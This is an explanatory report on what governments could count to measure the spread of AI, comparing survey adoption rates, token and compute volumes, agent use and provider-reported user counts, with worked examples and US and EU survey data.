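# What governments should count when measuring the spread of AI systems

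## What it means for AI to spread, and what a count is for

AI diffusion is the spread of AI systems through an economy or a population, including who uses them, how much, and for what. Governments want to measure it because decisions about retraining, power supply, and which companies to supervise depend on how far AI has spread. A statistical office can ask firms whether they use AI. It can also try to find out how many people open a chatbot in a given week, how much text the models process, how many chips are in data centres, how many AI programs are running at a given moment, or how much money AI companies take in. These numbers change at very different speeds and sometimes in opposite directions, so a government's estimate of AI's spread depends in large part on which one it uses.

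### How many use it, and how much each one uses

Economists studied the diffusion of technology long before AI, with hybrid corn and factory machinery among the early cases. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) gives their traditional measure as Y = m / M, where m is the number of people or firms that have adopted a technology so far and M is the number of potential adopters. Over time, this share usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off.

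The share measures the extensive margin, meaning how many people or firms use the technology at all. It leaves out the intensive margin, which is how much each of them uses it. A company counts as one adopter when a single worker has the technology and still counts as one when every worker has it. Comin and Mestieri use payment cards to show how the margins combine: card transactions per head equal the fraction of people who hold a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per holder. The same identity works for AI:

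use per head = (users ÷ population) × (use per user)

The traditional share of adopters leaves out how intensively each adopter uses a technology, which can be the larger factor. Around 1910, differences in how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms explained most of the productivity gap between countries. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that the S-curve no longer fits well once the data include intensity. Of the 3,921 cases that Comin and Mestieri could evaluate, the curve fitted badly in 53%, in 1,098 of those cases because the ceiling kept rising. This matters for forecasting because a share of adopters can never pass 100%, while use per adopter has no such limit.

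Gaps between countries can narrow on one margin while widening on another. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries new technologies reached poor countries with less and less delay after rich ones, while the gap in how intensively countries used them after arrival grew.

For AI, the best evidence on both margins comes from the companies that sell it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product. Its output, measured in tokens (the small units in which models read and write), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers in June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold. If total output in June was 1, it rose by about 6, and existing customers supplied about 3 of that. So roughly half the growth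 came from new firms and half from deeper use in existing ones. But deeper use in a firm can mean that more of its staff started using the product, which is growth on the extensive margin if we count workers, so a claim about either margin is incomplete without the unit being counted.

### Tokens, compute, instances and agents

AI companies meter and bill use in tokens, which are small units of text, image or sound. A text token is roughly a word fragment. The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026), a column from The New York Times, puts 10,000 tokens at about 7,500 words, the amount a student might use on one essay with several rounds of revision.

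Compute means computing work, or the capacity to do it. Work is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Capacity is measured in operations per second, or in chips of some reference type. Companies use compute to train a model and then for inference, which is running the trained model to produce output. Inference compute rises and falls with use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes separating inference for a company's own coding and research agents from inference for outside customers. An AI company can be among the heaviest users of its own product, and this internal use doesn't appear in its sales.

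An instance is one copy of a model working on one task at a given moment. A popular model runs as many instances at once. An agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction between steps. The line between an agent and a chatbot is blurry in practice. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's agent product, Codex, with ChatGPT during one week of June 2026. It found that 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. Anyone who counts agents has to decide whether to include chatbot turns that use tools.

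The distinction between stocks and flows applies to all of these. A stock is a quantity at a moment, such as the chips in a data centre or the instances running at noon. A flow is a quantity over a period, such as tokens per day or revenue per quarter. A small stock of chips running round the clock can produce more tokens than a large one that is mostly idle. Counts of "active users" depend on the length of the window, so the same service has more monthly users than weekly ones, and the two figures are not comparable.

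### An insurer with 1,000 staff

An invented example shows how much the counts can diverge. In year 1, 300 of an insurer's 1,000 staff use a chatbot. Each user sends 20 prompts a day, and each prompt and its answer together use 1,000 tokens. The total is 6 million tokens a day, which cost $60 at $10 per million.

In year 2 the same 300 people have moved to agents. Each starts 5 jobs a day, and each job takes 400,000 tokens, because the agent reads files, tries things, checks the result and tries again. Together they use 600 million tokens a day. The price has dropped to $2 per million, so the insurer pays $1,200 a day. The newer model needs half as much compute per token.

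Each job lasts 24 minutes, so the 1,500 daily jobs take 600 hours of running time. Spread over an eight-hour day, that is about 75 instances running at once. If a chatbot answer in year 1 took ten seconds, the 6,000 daily prompts kept only about 2 instances busy.

| Count | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 1 | 1 | none |
| Staff using AI | 300 | 300 | none |
| Requests per day | 6,000 | 1,500 | down by three-quarters |
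| Revenue to the provider per day | $60 | $1,200 | 20-fold |
| Instances running at once | about 2 | about 75 | about 36-fold |
| Compute per day (year 1 = 1) | 1 | 50 | 50-fold |
| Tokens per day | 6 million | 600 million | 100-fold |

The rows of the table measure the spread of AI in different ways, and all of them are correct. AI use did not change on the extensive margin, so a survey of firms or workers would find no difference. A count of messages would show a decline. Revenue rose less than tokens because the price fell to a fifth (100 × 1/5 = 20), and compute rose less because each token took half as much compute to produce (100 × 1/2 = 50). The electricity company cares about compute and the tax office about revenue, while whoever plans staff training still has 300 people to train. The table does not show how much of the insurer's work AI now does, which is probably what most people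 mean by the spread of AI. Token counts don't measure this, because an agent can use 400,000 tokens on a claim without settling it.

The insurer's figures are on the modest side. The Star quotes an estimate by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, that one agent running full time uses 700 million tokens a week. That is about 4 million an hour, against 1 million an hour for the insurer's agents. Real usage is similarly lopsided. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of people with organisational accounts at OpenAI had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet it produced 63.3% of those accounts' output tokens. Fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts had used it, yet it produced 16.5% of those accounts' output tokens. The researchers conclude that active users, chats and message volume "may become less informative" as agents spread. They work for OpenAI or under contract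 to it, OpenAI sells tokens, and the data cover only its own products, but it is hard to attribute a gap between 17% and 63% to any of these facts.

### Three uses for a number

The oldest reason to count is to describe the economy. Such a count has to cover everyone and keep its definitions steady for years, but it can usually be some months late. *Counting AI*, a proposal from the American think tank Brookings, gives the example of a jump in an industry's output per hour. The cause may be better technology, or firms may have cut staff because demand was weak. Data on AI use in that industry over time would help economists distinguish the two. China's government already publishes a national token total.

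A number can also serve as a trigger, meaning a threshold in a rule that creates an obligation or starts a review when it is crossed. The European Union's AI Act uses the compute that goes into training a model in this way. Triggers have to meet different requirements from other numbers. A trigger must apply to one identifiable company, the company must be able to work out in advance which side of the threshold it is on, and the figure must hold up if challenged in court. The share of American firms that use AI, 18%, is a good statistic, but it can't be a trigger because it doesn't describe any one company.

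A count can also give early warning, if it changes far enough ahead of the outcome policymakers care about for them to act. Brookings suggests that a surge of AI use in legal services might foreshadow a change in the demand for lawyers, so that retraining could start early. An early-warning count can be rough, because a false alarm leads to a study rather than a lawsuit. Whether AI use changes before employment is an empirical question, and there is only a short history of AI use to test it on.

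At the insurer, the share of staff using AI would work well enough as a description, but it would have been useless as a warning because it stayed the same while everything else changed.

### Five tests

Governments can compare possible counts by asking whether each one tracks what matters, whether they can observe it, whether it keeps its meaning as the technology changes, whether people can game it, and whether it is available in time.

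A Brookings briefing (2026) cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of their firms actively used AI. The executives used it for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and about 90% of the firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The 70% figure is a reasonable count of firms that have tried AI, but using it to measure how much AI has changed their work would badly overstate the change.

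Governments can run surveys, but respondents may not know whether they use AI. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, points out that AI is often built into specialised software, where workers use it without realising. AI companies have much better data in their automatic logs, known as provider records or telemetry, but each company holds only its own. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, estimated the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies, and had to rely on Microsoft's logs alone. Companies may also limit what they release. Chatterji and colleagues published growth relative to June 2025, and for their analysis of public companies they used only a random sample of OpenAI's customers, to protect commercially sensitive information. A government that wants the totals would need either a voluntary agreement or a law.

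A count should keep the same meaning over time. In the insurer example, a token in year 1 is part of an answer that somebody read, while in year 2 most tokens are an agent's working notes. Survey definitions also change. When the US Census Bureau reworded one question in November 2025, the reported share of firms using AI rose from 10% to 17%. Goldschlag adds that respondents' own idea of what "AI" means changes as the technology does, even if the question stays the same.

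To game a count is to change the number without changing what it is meant to measure. The standard reference is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to steer inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen. He remarked at a conference, in what he meant as a throwaway line, that a steady pattern in the data usually breaks down when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

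A proxy can fail without anyone cheating. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant with four kinds of failure. In the first, the proxy differs from the goal in a way that turns out to matter. In the extremal kind, a relationship that held in the normal range fails far outside it; tokens might track work fairly well at 20 prompts a day and hardly at all at 2 million tokens per person. In the causal kind, two things are correlated but neither causes the other. Firms that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were already larger and spent more on research, so a government that saw them prosper and subsidised tokens for everyone else might greatly increase token use without increasing prosperity. Only the adversarial kind, where people manipulate the proxy on purpose, is gaming in the strict sense.

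Some employees have already inflated their token use because it was being ranked. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began ranking staff by token consumption, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Some employees responded by setting agents to work on tasks nobody needed. Amazon had told staff that the rankings would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected managers were looking anyway, Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, an employee's home-made leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days across roughly 85,000 workers, or about 700 million each. Not all of that was waste. Meta's chief technology officer said the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and became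 five to ten times more productive. Amazon reportedly closed its leaderboard after costs rose without a matching gain for the business, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers. *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (ABC News, 2026) reports that employers more generally were cutting back by July 2026. A national token series would have recorded both the rise and the fall as changes in the spread of AI.

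The mild pressure in these cases raised the number. A legal threshold would create stronger pressure, usually to lower it. Suppose a rule applied to any customer that uses more than 500 million tokens a day. The insurer could split its 600 million between two providers and fall below the threshold within hours, while still running the same jobs.

**Timeliness.** The United States has a large and careful survey of firms, the Annual Business Survey. Its 2023 edition covered AI use from 2020 to 2022, and the results came out in the autumn of 2024. By comparison, the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. On the survey's schedule, the insurer's year 1 figures would reach the ministry in year 3, when the chatbot they describe had been out of use for at least a year. The Census Bureau also runs a much lighter survey, the Business Trends and Outlook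 Survey, and releases results every two weeks from data less than a month old. Only 10 to 15% of the firms contacted respond, and, as Brookings notes in *Counting AI*, the survey is not designed to measure how intensively firms use AI.

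## Firms and workers that say they use AI

Surveys count a firm or worker as an adopter if they answer yes to a particular question about AI. The wording determines which uses count, what counts as AI and what period the question covers. Small changes to any of these can nearly double the adoption rate. The United States has reworded its question twice since November 2025, so its figures help show how much the wording matters.

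### Three American wordings

The US Census Bureau sends the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) to about 1.2 million employers outside farming. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the bureau splits the sample into six panels of about 200,000. Each panel fills in a nine-minute form every 12 weeks for a year, so a different panel answers every two weeks. Firms can answer the AI question with yes, no or "do not know". The bureau doesn't edit the answers, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, so the national rate depends on what each respondent takes AI to mean.

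From September 2023 to October 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025. The phrase predates chatbots. Slides from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2024) show it in the 2018 Annual Business Survey, in which the Census Bureau asked about ten technologies, including machine vision and automated guided vehicles. The wording is sensible for a robot trolley in a factory but fits a chatbot badly. EIG, an American think tank, points out that firms also use AI to write marketing material, organise their tax records or think up new products, none of which is production on a strict reading.

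On 17 November 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions" and kept the rest of the question the same. The rate rose from about 10% to 17.3%. It then climbed slowly to 24.6% for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, according to the copy of the bureau's series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment company, published a chart in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees seemed to have started falling. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew it a year later and got about 40% for the same group, compared with about 12% in the original. The survey's wording had changed in between, so the new chart doesn't show whether the dip was real.

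The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and so far the share expecting to has been close to the later rate of use. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026). More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the rate in mid-June was 20.6%.

The third wording followed President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change legal definitions, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Since 19 October the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder of the former name and a new list of examples. The rate fell to 24.2% in the first round and recovered to 25.0% in the round ending 1 November. The dip is weak evidence that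 the new wording affected answers, because the rate had dropped 1.4 points between two rounds in early 2026 with no change of wording. The share answering "do not know" also rose, to 13.9%, though nobody has established that the new name caused it, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026).

### Europe's list of eight technologies

The European figures come from a yearly survey that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates in 32 countries. Alexander Bick and four co-authors compare it with BTOS in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Eurostat's questionnaire lists eight technologies, such as machine learning, speech recognition and software that generates language. A firm that uses any of them for any business purpose counts as an adopter. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than 10 employees.

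By this definition, 7.7% of EU firms used AI in 2021 and 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The 2025 figure is the latest EU-wide, but national offices' results for 2026 suggest it is already well out of date. The share of firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year in Germany, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and from 38% to 55% in Finland, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

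A looser definition gives a higher number again. In a European Commission poll of small and mid-sized companies, published in October 2026, 42% said they used "AI and algorithmic management". Algorithmic management covers digital systems that help managers assign tasks or draw up shifts, and only some of these contain AI. Most of the users described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

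### The prediction of 34%

Bick and his co-authors tried to explain why about 35% to 40% of American workers said they used AI on the job when BTOS put the share of firms using it at 5% to 7%. They also asked why Europe appeared to have a smaller share of workers using AI than the United States but a larger share of firms.

The economists' explanation was that the American question, which asked about production, missed most of what firms do with AI. European firms report what they use AI for as well as which technologies they use, so the economists could check how much a question about production would miss there. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes and 23% in accounting, but only about 21% use it in production. On average, the share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is five times the share that use it in production.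 Countries with a high share on one measure also tend to have a high share on the other, so one can be predicted from the other.

In early 2025 the BTOS rate was about 7%. The EU average for production was about 4%, and only Austria and Sweden were above the United States. Placing the American 7% on the European pattern gave a predicted rate of 34% for any purpose, roughly the level of the Netherlands. (Multiplying by five gives 35%, so the result doesn't depend much on how exactly one fits the pattern.)

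When the Census Bureau broadened its question, 17% of firms reported using AI, half the predicted share. The prediction misses by more if it starts from the October 2025 rate of AI use in production, which had risen to 10%. The European pattern implies that the broader wording would raise that rate by about 35 points, to 45.4%, but it added only 7.

The St. Louis Fed economists conclude that the gap between worker and firm surveys was mostly illusory. The jump from 10% to 17% is strong evidence that question wording matters, since it is implausible that 7% of American firms took up AI within a few weeks. It is not good evidence for the 34% figure, because the only direct test of that figure produced a very different result.

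Firm size doesn't explain the discrepancy. Dropping firms with fewer than 10 employees from BTOS changes little because small firms use AI at similar rates. In Willison's figures for October 2026, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, against 22.1% of firms with 10 to 19. The economists think the list of technologies in the survey question is a better explanation. A manager who sees "speech recognition" on a form may remember the software that transcribes the firm's calls, but think only of chatbots when asked about AI in general. They point out that the Census Bureau found higher rates when it asked about more technologies or more functions in extra sets of questions, called supplements.

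The 7% may also have been the wrong figure to multiply by five. A European firm that uses AI to draft client letters can tick a box for administration or marketing. An American firm had no such box before November 2025, and a law office might well have counted client letters as part of producing its services. In that case the American 7% already included some uses that European firms report under other categories, and multiplying it by five gives too high a figure. Giving both questionnaires to the same firms would test this directly.

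### Counting firms, or the people who work in them

Most firms are small, and large firms are more likely to use AI, so it matters whether each firm counts once or in proportion to its staff:

firm-weighted rate = firms that use AI ÷ all firms

employment-weighted rate = employees of firms that use AI ÷ all employees

Suppose there are ten firms, nine with 10 employees each and one with 110, and only the largest uses AI. The firm-weighted rate is 10% (1 of 10 firms), but the employment-weighted rate is 55% (110 of 200 employees). In the 2018 Annual Business Survey, fewer than 6% of American firms used any of the AI-related technologies on the form, but the employment-weighted rate was 18%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports American rates of 18% and 32%, respectively, for the winter of 2025–26.

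The employment-weighted rate of 32% means that 32% of employees work for a firm where somebody uses AI, not that 32% use it themselves. An insurer with 300 chatbot users among 1,000 staff adds all 1,000 to the count. For a ministry that wants to know how many people AI might affect, this is still the better of the two rates, because a firm-weighted rate counts a two-person bakery the same as a bank.

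Weighting also partly explains why executive surveys produce such high numbers. The 70% that Brookings cites comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed senior executives in four countries and found a rate of 69%. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of the gap between such surveys and the official ones to weighting. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the Census Bureau's own employment-weighted rate is less than half as high.

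Payments are another way to define an adopter. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter if it pays for an AI product. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) gives a rate of 46.6% in January 2026, and the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a rate above half by September. Payment data don't depend on anyone's memory. But they cover only Ramp's customers, who are probably not typical American firms. They also miss the use of free chatbots and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

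### Asking the workers

Worker surveys avoid the problem of one person answering for a whole company. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a regular survey of American adults, about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*).

The share of workers who use AI on the job can't be larger than the employment-weighted share of firms where somebody uses it, because every worker who uses AI on the job works for such a firm. But 41% of workers say they use AI, while the employment-weighted share of firms that say they use it is 32%. The worker and firm surveys therefore can't both be accurate if they cover the same workplaces.

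The difference may arise partly because the surveys cover different people. A population survey can include civil servants and self-employed people, but BTOS includes neither. The reference periods may also differ, since BTOS counts only the previous two weeks. But some of the difference must come from how firms interpret the question. When the Census Bureau asked firms whether their workers used AI in work-related tasks, 23% said yes, or 41% weighted by employment. That could match a 41% share of workers using AI only if every employee of those firms used it, so firms are very likely still under-reporting.

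Here are the rates for a single winter, most of them for the United States:

| Who counts as an adopter | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 10% | St. Louis Fed, October 2025 |
| Firms using AI in any business function | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, winter 2025–26 |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | the same |
| Employees of firms using AI in any function | 32% | the same |
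| Employees of firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | 41% | the same |
| People who use generative AI for work | about 41% | Allen, November 2025 |
| Businesses that pay for AI | 46.6% | Ramp, January 2026 |
| Firms using AI according to their executives (four countries) | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues, February 2026 |

A minister could quote any of these as "the adoption rate" and be telling the truth.

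### How much of the firm uses it

The Census Bureau ran a second AI supplement to BTOS between November 2025 and February 2026 to see how far AI use extends inside firms that report using it. The supplement asked about 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and research, and about the tasks workers do with AI. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%.

Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Bonney and colleagues note in a poster on the same data that production was among the functions where firms were least likely to use AI. For two years, the official American survey question had asked about AI use in production.

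Writing or editing was the most common task for which workers used AI, at 85%, followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Of the firms whose workers used AI, 65% limited it to three or fewer tasks.

The supplement allows a stricter measure of adoption. If 18% of firms use AI and 43% of those use it in more than three functions, about 8% of American firms use it in at least four. This lower rate better reflects how far AI has become part of the way firms work.

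Broader use of AI within a firm also seems to be associated with effects that the yes/no adoption rate doesn't capture. In both supplements, the bureau asked how AI had changed the firm's total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, when about 5% of firms used AI, 2.8% of answers were "increased" and 2.6% were "decreased". Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, as Tabarrok reports. The adoption rate had more than tripled, partly because the question was reworded, but the reported effect on jobs had hardly changed. Within the second supplement, however, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or invested more in their operations to accommodate it. After controlling for those two factors, it found no significant link between wider use in workers' tasks and job cuts. These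 are correlations in a single cross-section, and firms that were planning to shrink anyway may have bought more AI.

### AI that firms don't know they have

Goldschlag's point that workers use AI inside specialised software without realising it also applies to the people who fill in surveys. Until October 2026 the first example of AI on the BTOS form was machine learning, which email services have used for years to catch spam. A literal reading of the question would make nearly every firm with an email account an adopter, but respondents evidently use their own idea of what AI is. The rate can therefore rise because firms started using AI, or because a supplier put an "AI" label on software they already had.

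Listing technologies on a survey form helps only a little. A manager reading Eurostat's list may remember that the firm's phone system recognises speech, but won't learn from it that the accounting software runs a fraud detector in the background. The fraud detector doesn't show up in payment data either, because the firm pays for the accounting software and not for AI.

Some respondents can't tell whether their firm uses AI, and statisticians can use their "do not know" answers to put bounds on the rate. In late 2026 about 25% of American firms said they used AI and 13.9% said they didn't know. If none of the uncertain firms used AI, the rate would be 25%, and if all of them did, it would be about 39%. That range is far wider than any six-month change in the rate, and it doesn't account for firms that wrongly answered no.

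### Staff who use AI without the firm

Some employees use AI at firms that have not adopted it. Since 23% of firms reported that their workers used AI in tasks and 18% reported using it in a business function, at least 5% of firms must have had workers using AI without using it in a business function. The true share is higher, because some firms reported use in a business function but none in workers' tasks.

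Whether these firms count as adopters depends on the purpose of the count. A regulator worried about client records ending up in a public chatbot should include them, while an economist studying investment should probably leave them out, since they have invested nothing. The 23% includes only the use that the person filling in the form knew about. If an employee pastes contracts into a chatbot on a private phone, that use would appear in a worker survey, and might appear in the provider's usage logs, but an employer who doesn't know about it would still report no use.

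### When most firms say yes

The share of American firms that say they use AI is 25%. It rose by 7.3 points in the ten and a half months before the latest rewording of the survey question, and at that pace it would take about three more years to reach half of all firms. The share is rising faster in Britain, where it went from 16% to 32% in a year, according to a government survey reported in Ingham (2026), *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

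In spring 2026, 83% of Finnish firms with at least 100 employees used AI, as did 96% of firms in publishing, content production and ICT services. The rate in that sector can rise by only 4 more percentage points, however much more work AI does there.

As AI use spreads, the yes/no rate still identifies the firms left behind, which matters if small firms lag. In the United States, AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate would also show firms giving up on AI. The second supplement included a question on why firms don't use AI, and the answers become more interesting as the remaining non-users become fewer and less typical.

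Where nearly all firms say they use AI, surveys need questions with more than two possible answers. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the full account of the British survey, also covers the share of staff who use AI, the business areas where they use it and how often. Managers have to guess what their colleagues do, so these answers are likely to be less accurate than a plain yes. But a rough estimate of the share of staff using AI can still change in a sector where 96% of firms have already said yes.

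## Users counted from providers' records

AI companies log every request their systems receive, so their records don't depend on what a manager remembers or takes "AI" to mean. But the logs record accounts and requests, so counting people from them requires a definition of a user. A user is usually defined as an account, or a person where the provider can identify one, that sends more than N requests within a period T.

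### How N and T change the total

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 accounts that are active at some point in a 28-day month. One hundred of them send 20 requests every day. Another 300 send two requests once a week. The remaining 600 each send one request all month, on dates spread evenly over the month.

| Period (T) | More than 0 requests | More than 1 | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average day | 164 | 143 | 100 |
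| Average week | 550 | 400 | 100 |
| 28 days | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |

The company could honestly report 1,000 users or 100. If a news story brought in another 1,000 people who each asked one question, the monthly figure in the first column would double and the other two columns wouldn't change. But a high N excludes the 300 weekly visitors, whom most people would call regular users.

Agents make the word "request" ambiguous too. Each agent user at the insurer starts five jobs a day, and one job may call the model hundreds of times. That worker sends about 100 requests a month if a request means an instruction from a person, and tens of thousands if it means a call to the model.

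A count of everyone who has ever used AI has no time limit. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) puts that count at more than 1.2 billion people. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 16.3% of people aged 15 to 64, or roughly 860 million, used AI in the second half of 2025. Some of the difference is people outside that age range, and much of the rest is probably people who tried a chatbot and stopped.

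### Reach

The EU's AI Act treats a model's reach as one factor that can make it a systemic risk. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how a regulator could measure reach. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. EU law already sets user thresholds, such as 10,000 registered business users in the AI Act and 45 million monthly users in the Digital Services Act, but the study is about what to count.

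It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a given model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes people who type a prompt, upload a document for analysis or generate a picture, but not people who read an AI-written article, scroll through a feed arranged by an AI system or have their email sorted by a spam filter. If indirect exposure counted, every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and a regulator could not use the number to tell models apart.

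Röttger and colleagues are concerned about bias. For example, a chatbot that leans slightly against AI regulation may sway a few users a little, and across millions of users this could shift public opinion, even if the model is not advanced. But the measure of reach excludes people who only read a model's output, so a slanted article that a journalist wrote with a model may influence a million people while adding only the journalist to the count. The measure therefore misses part of the harm it is meant to track, and the missing part grows as people publish more AI-written text.

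### The three proposed metrics

For people who log in, the metric is the number of registered users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a time period T. The company hosting the chatbot probably tracks this already and can restrict it to EU users fairly easily. One account usually corresponds to one person.

For chatbots that don't require an account, the provider would count unique IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. One person can appear under several addresses, for example at home, on a phone and through a VPN, a service that hides the user's own address. Röttger and colleagues treat this as slightly more noise. The method can also undercount users, since an office often shares one public address. The insurer's 300 chatbot users might then count as one.

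For the third metric, the provider would count the users who make more than N requests within T through the model's API, the interface other software uses to call it. The study recommends this over counting API keys, the passwords that programs use, because one customer may create many keys and a key isn't tied to a particular model. Counting requests would be worse still, since a single customer can make millions.

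An API customer may be a company with its own app. If a homework app with 50,000 pupils runs on another company's model, the model's provider sees only one account. Röttger and colleagues accept that the API count is too low, by an amount that is hard to quantify, and want the company behind the app to report its own users as well.

Adding the reports together counts some people more than once. The app's API account is counted in addition to its pupils, which hardly matters. But a person may also use the same model through different providers. If the model is available in its developer's chatbot, in office software and in several phone apps, a person who uses three of them is counted three times. The overall effect should be negligible according to the study, but the study gives no figures, and this seems optimistic for a popular model.

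### Why not surveys or downloads

A survey would spare the regulator from depending on the companies, but Röttger and colleagues reject it because the relevant part of the AI Act applies to models, not products. People know that they use ChatGPT, but few could name the model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The regulator would also need to survey a large representative sample in every member state, perhaps monthly, because models gain and lose users quickly.

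Anyone can look up public proxies for popularity, such as downloads from Hugging Face (a site that hosts models), stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, search volume or news coverage. But a regulator can't use them to determine how many people in the EU used a model last month, or when that number fell back below a threshold. A company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, and a hobbyist may download it and never run it. Closed models have no downloads to count, and a determined company could easily inflate its mentions on social media.

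### Monthly reports to a regulator

Under the proposal, whoever makes a model available to users would have to report, whether or not they developed it. A cloud company that hosts another firm's model would report, and so would an employer with a model on its intranet, provided it has enough users. Company size would not matter, because a small start-up can have a very large number of users.

Each month the provider would upload a spreadsheet with one row per model and a column for each of the three metrics. The regulator would add up each model's figures across providers and compare the total with a threshold. Once covered by the rules, a provider would keep reporting until it could show that it no longer met the conditions. The study leaves open whether the AI Act allows the regulator to demand such reports.

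The regulator needs to set two thresholds, one for how many users a provider must have before it reports and one for how many a model must have before its reach counts towards systemic risk. Nobody can set either sensibly yet, because there is very little public information on how many people use each model, and even less for the EU. Röttger and colleagues expect a few providers to serve most users and many small ones to serve the rest. They guess that the reporting threshold will be in the thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of providers, and that the model threshold will be in the millions. The regulator could later adjust the reporting threshold so that the reports cover, for example, 90% of users.

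They suggest that reporting begin several months before anyone sets the thresholds or any duties apply. This order seems right because, as the example of the invented chatbot shows, a regulator that picked N without seeing the distribution of requests could be wrong about the number of users by a factor of ten. N should be higher than 1, to leave out one-off visits, but low enough to keep casual users.

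If a service with 30 million users spreads them over four models, however, or replaces its model every few months, the count for each model can change sharply while the service stays the same size. Governments that want to know how many people use AI would have to add up users across services instead, which makes double counting a serious problem.

### Microsoft's AI User Share

Microsoft has taken a different route, which needs no reports from other companies. Misra and colleagues start from Windows telemetry and scale it up to a whole country:

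AI User Share = (% of Microsoft users who use AI) × (% of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

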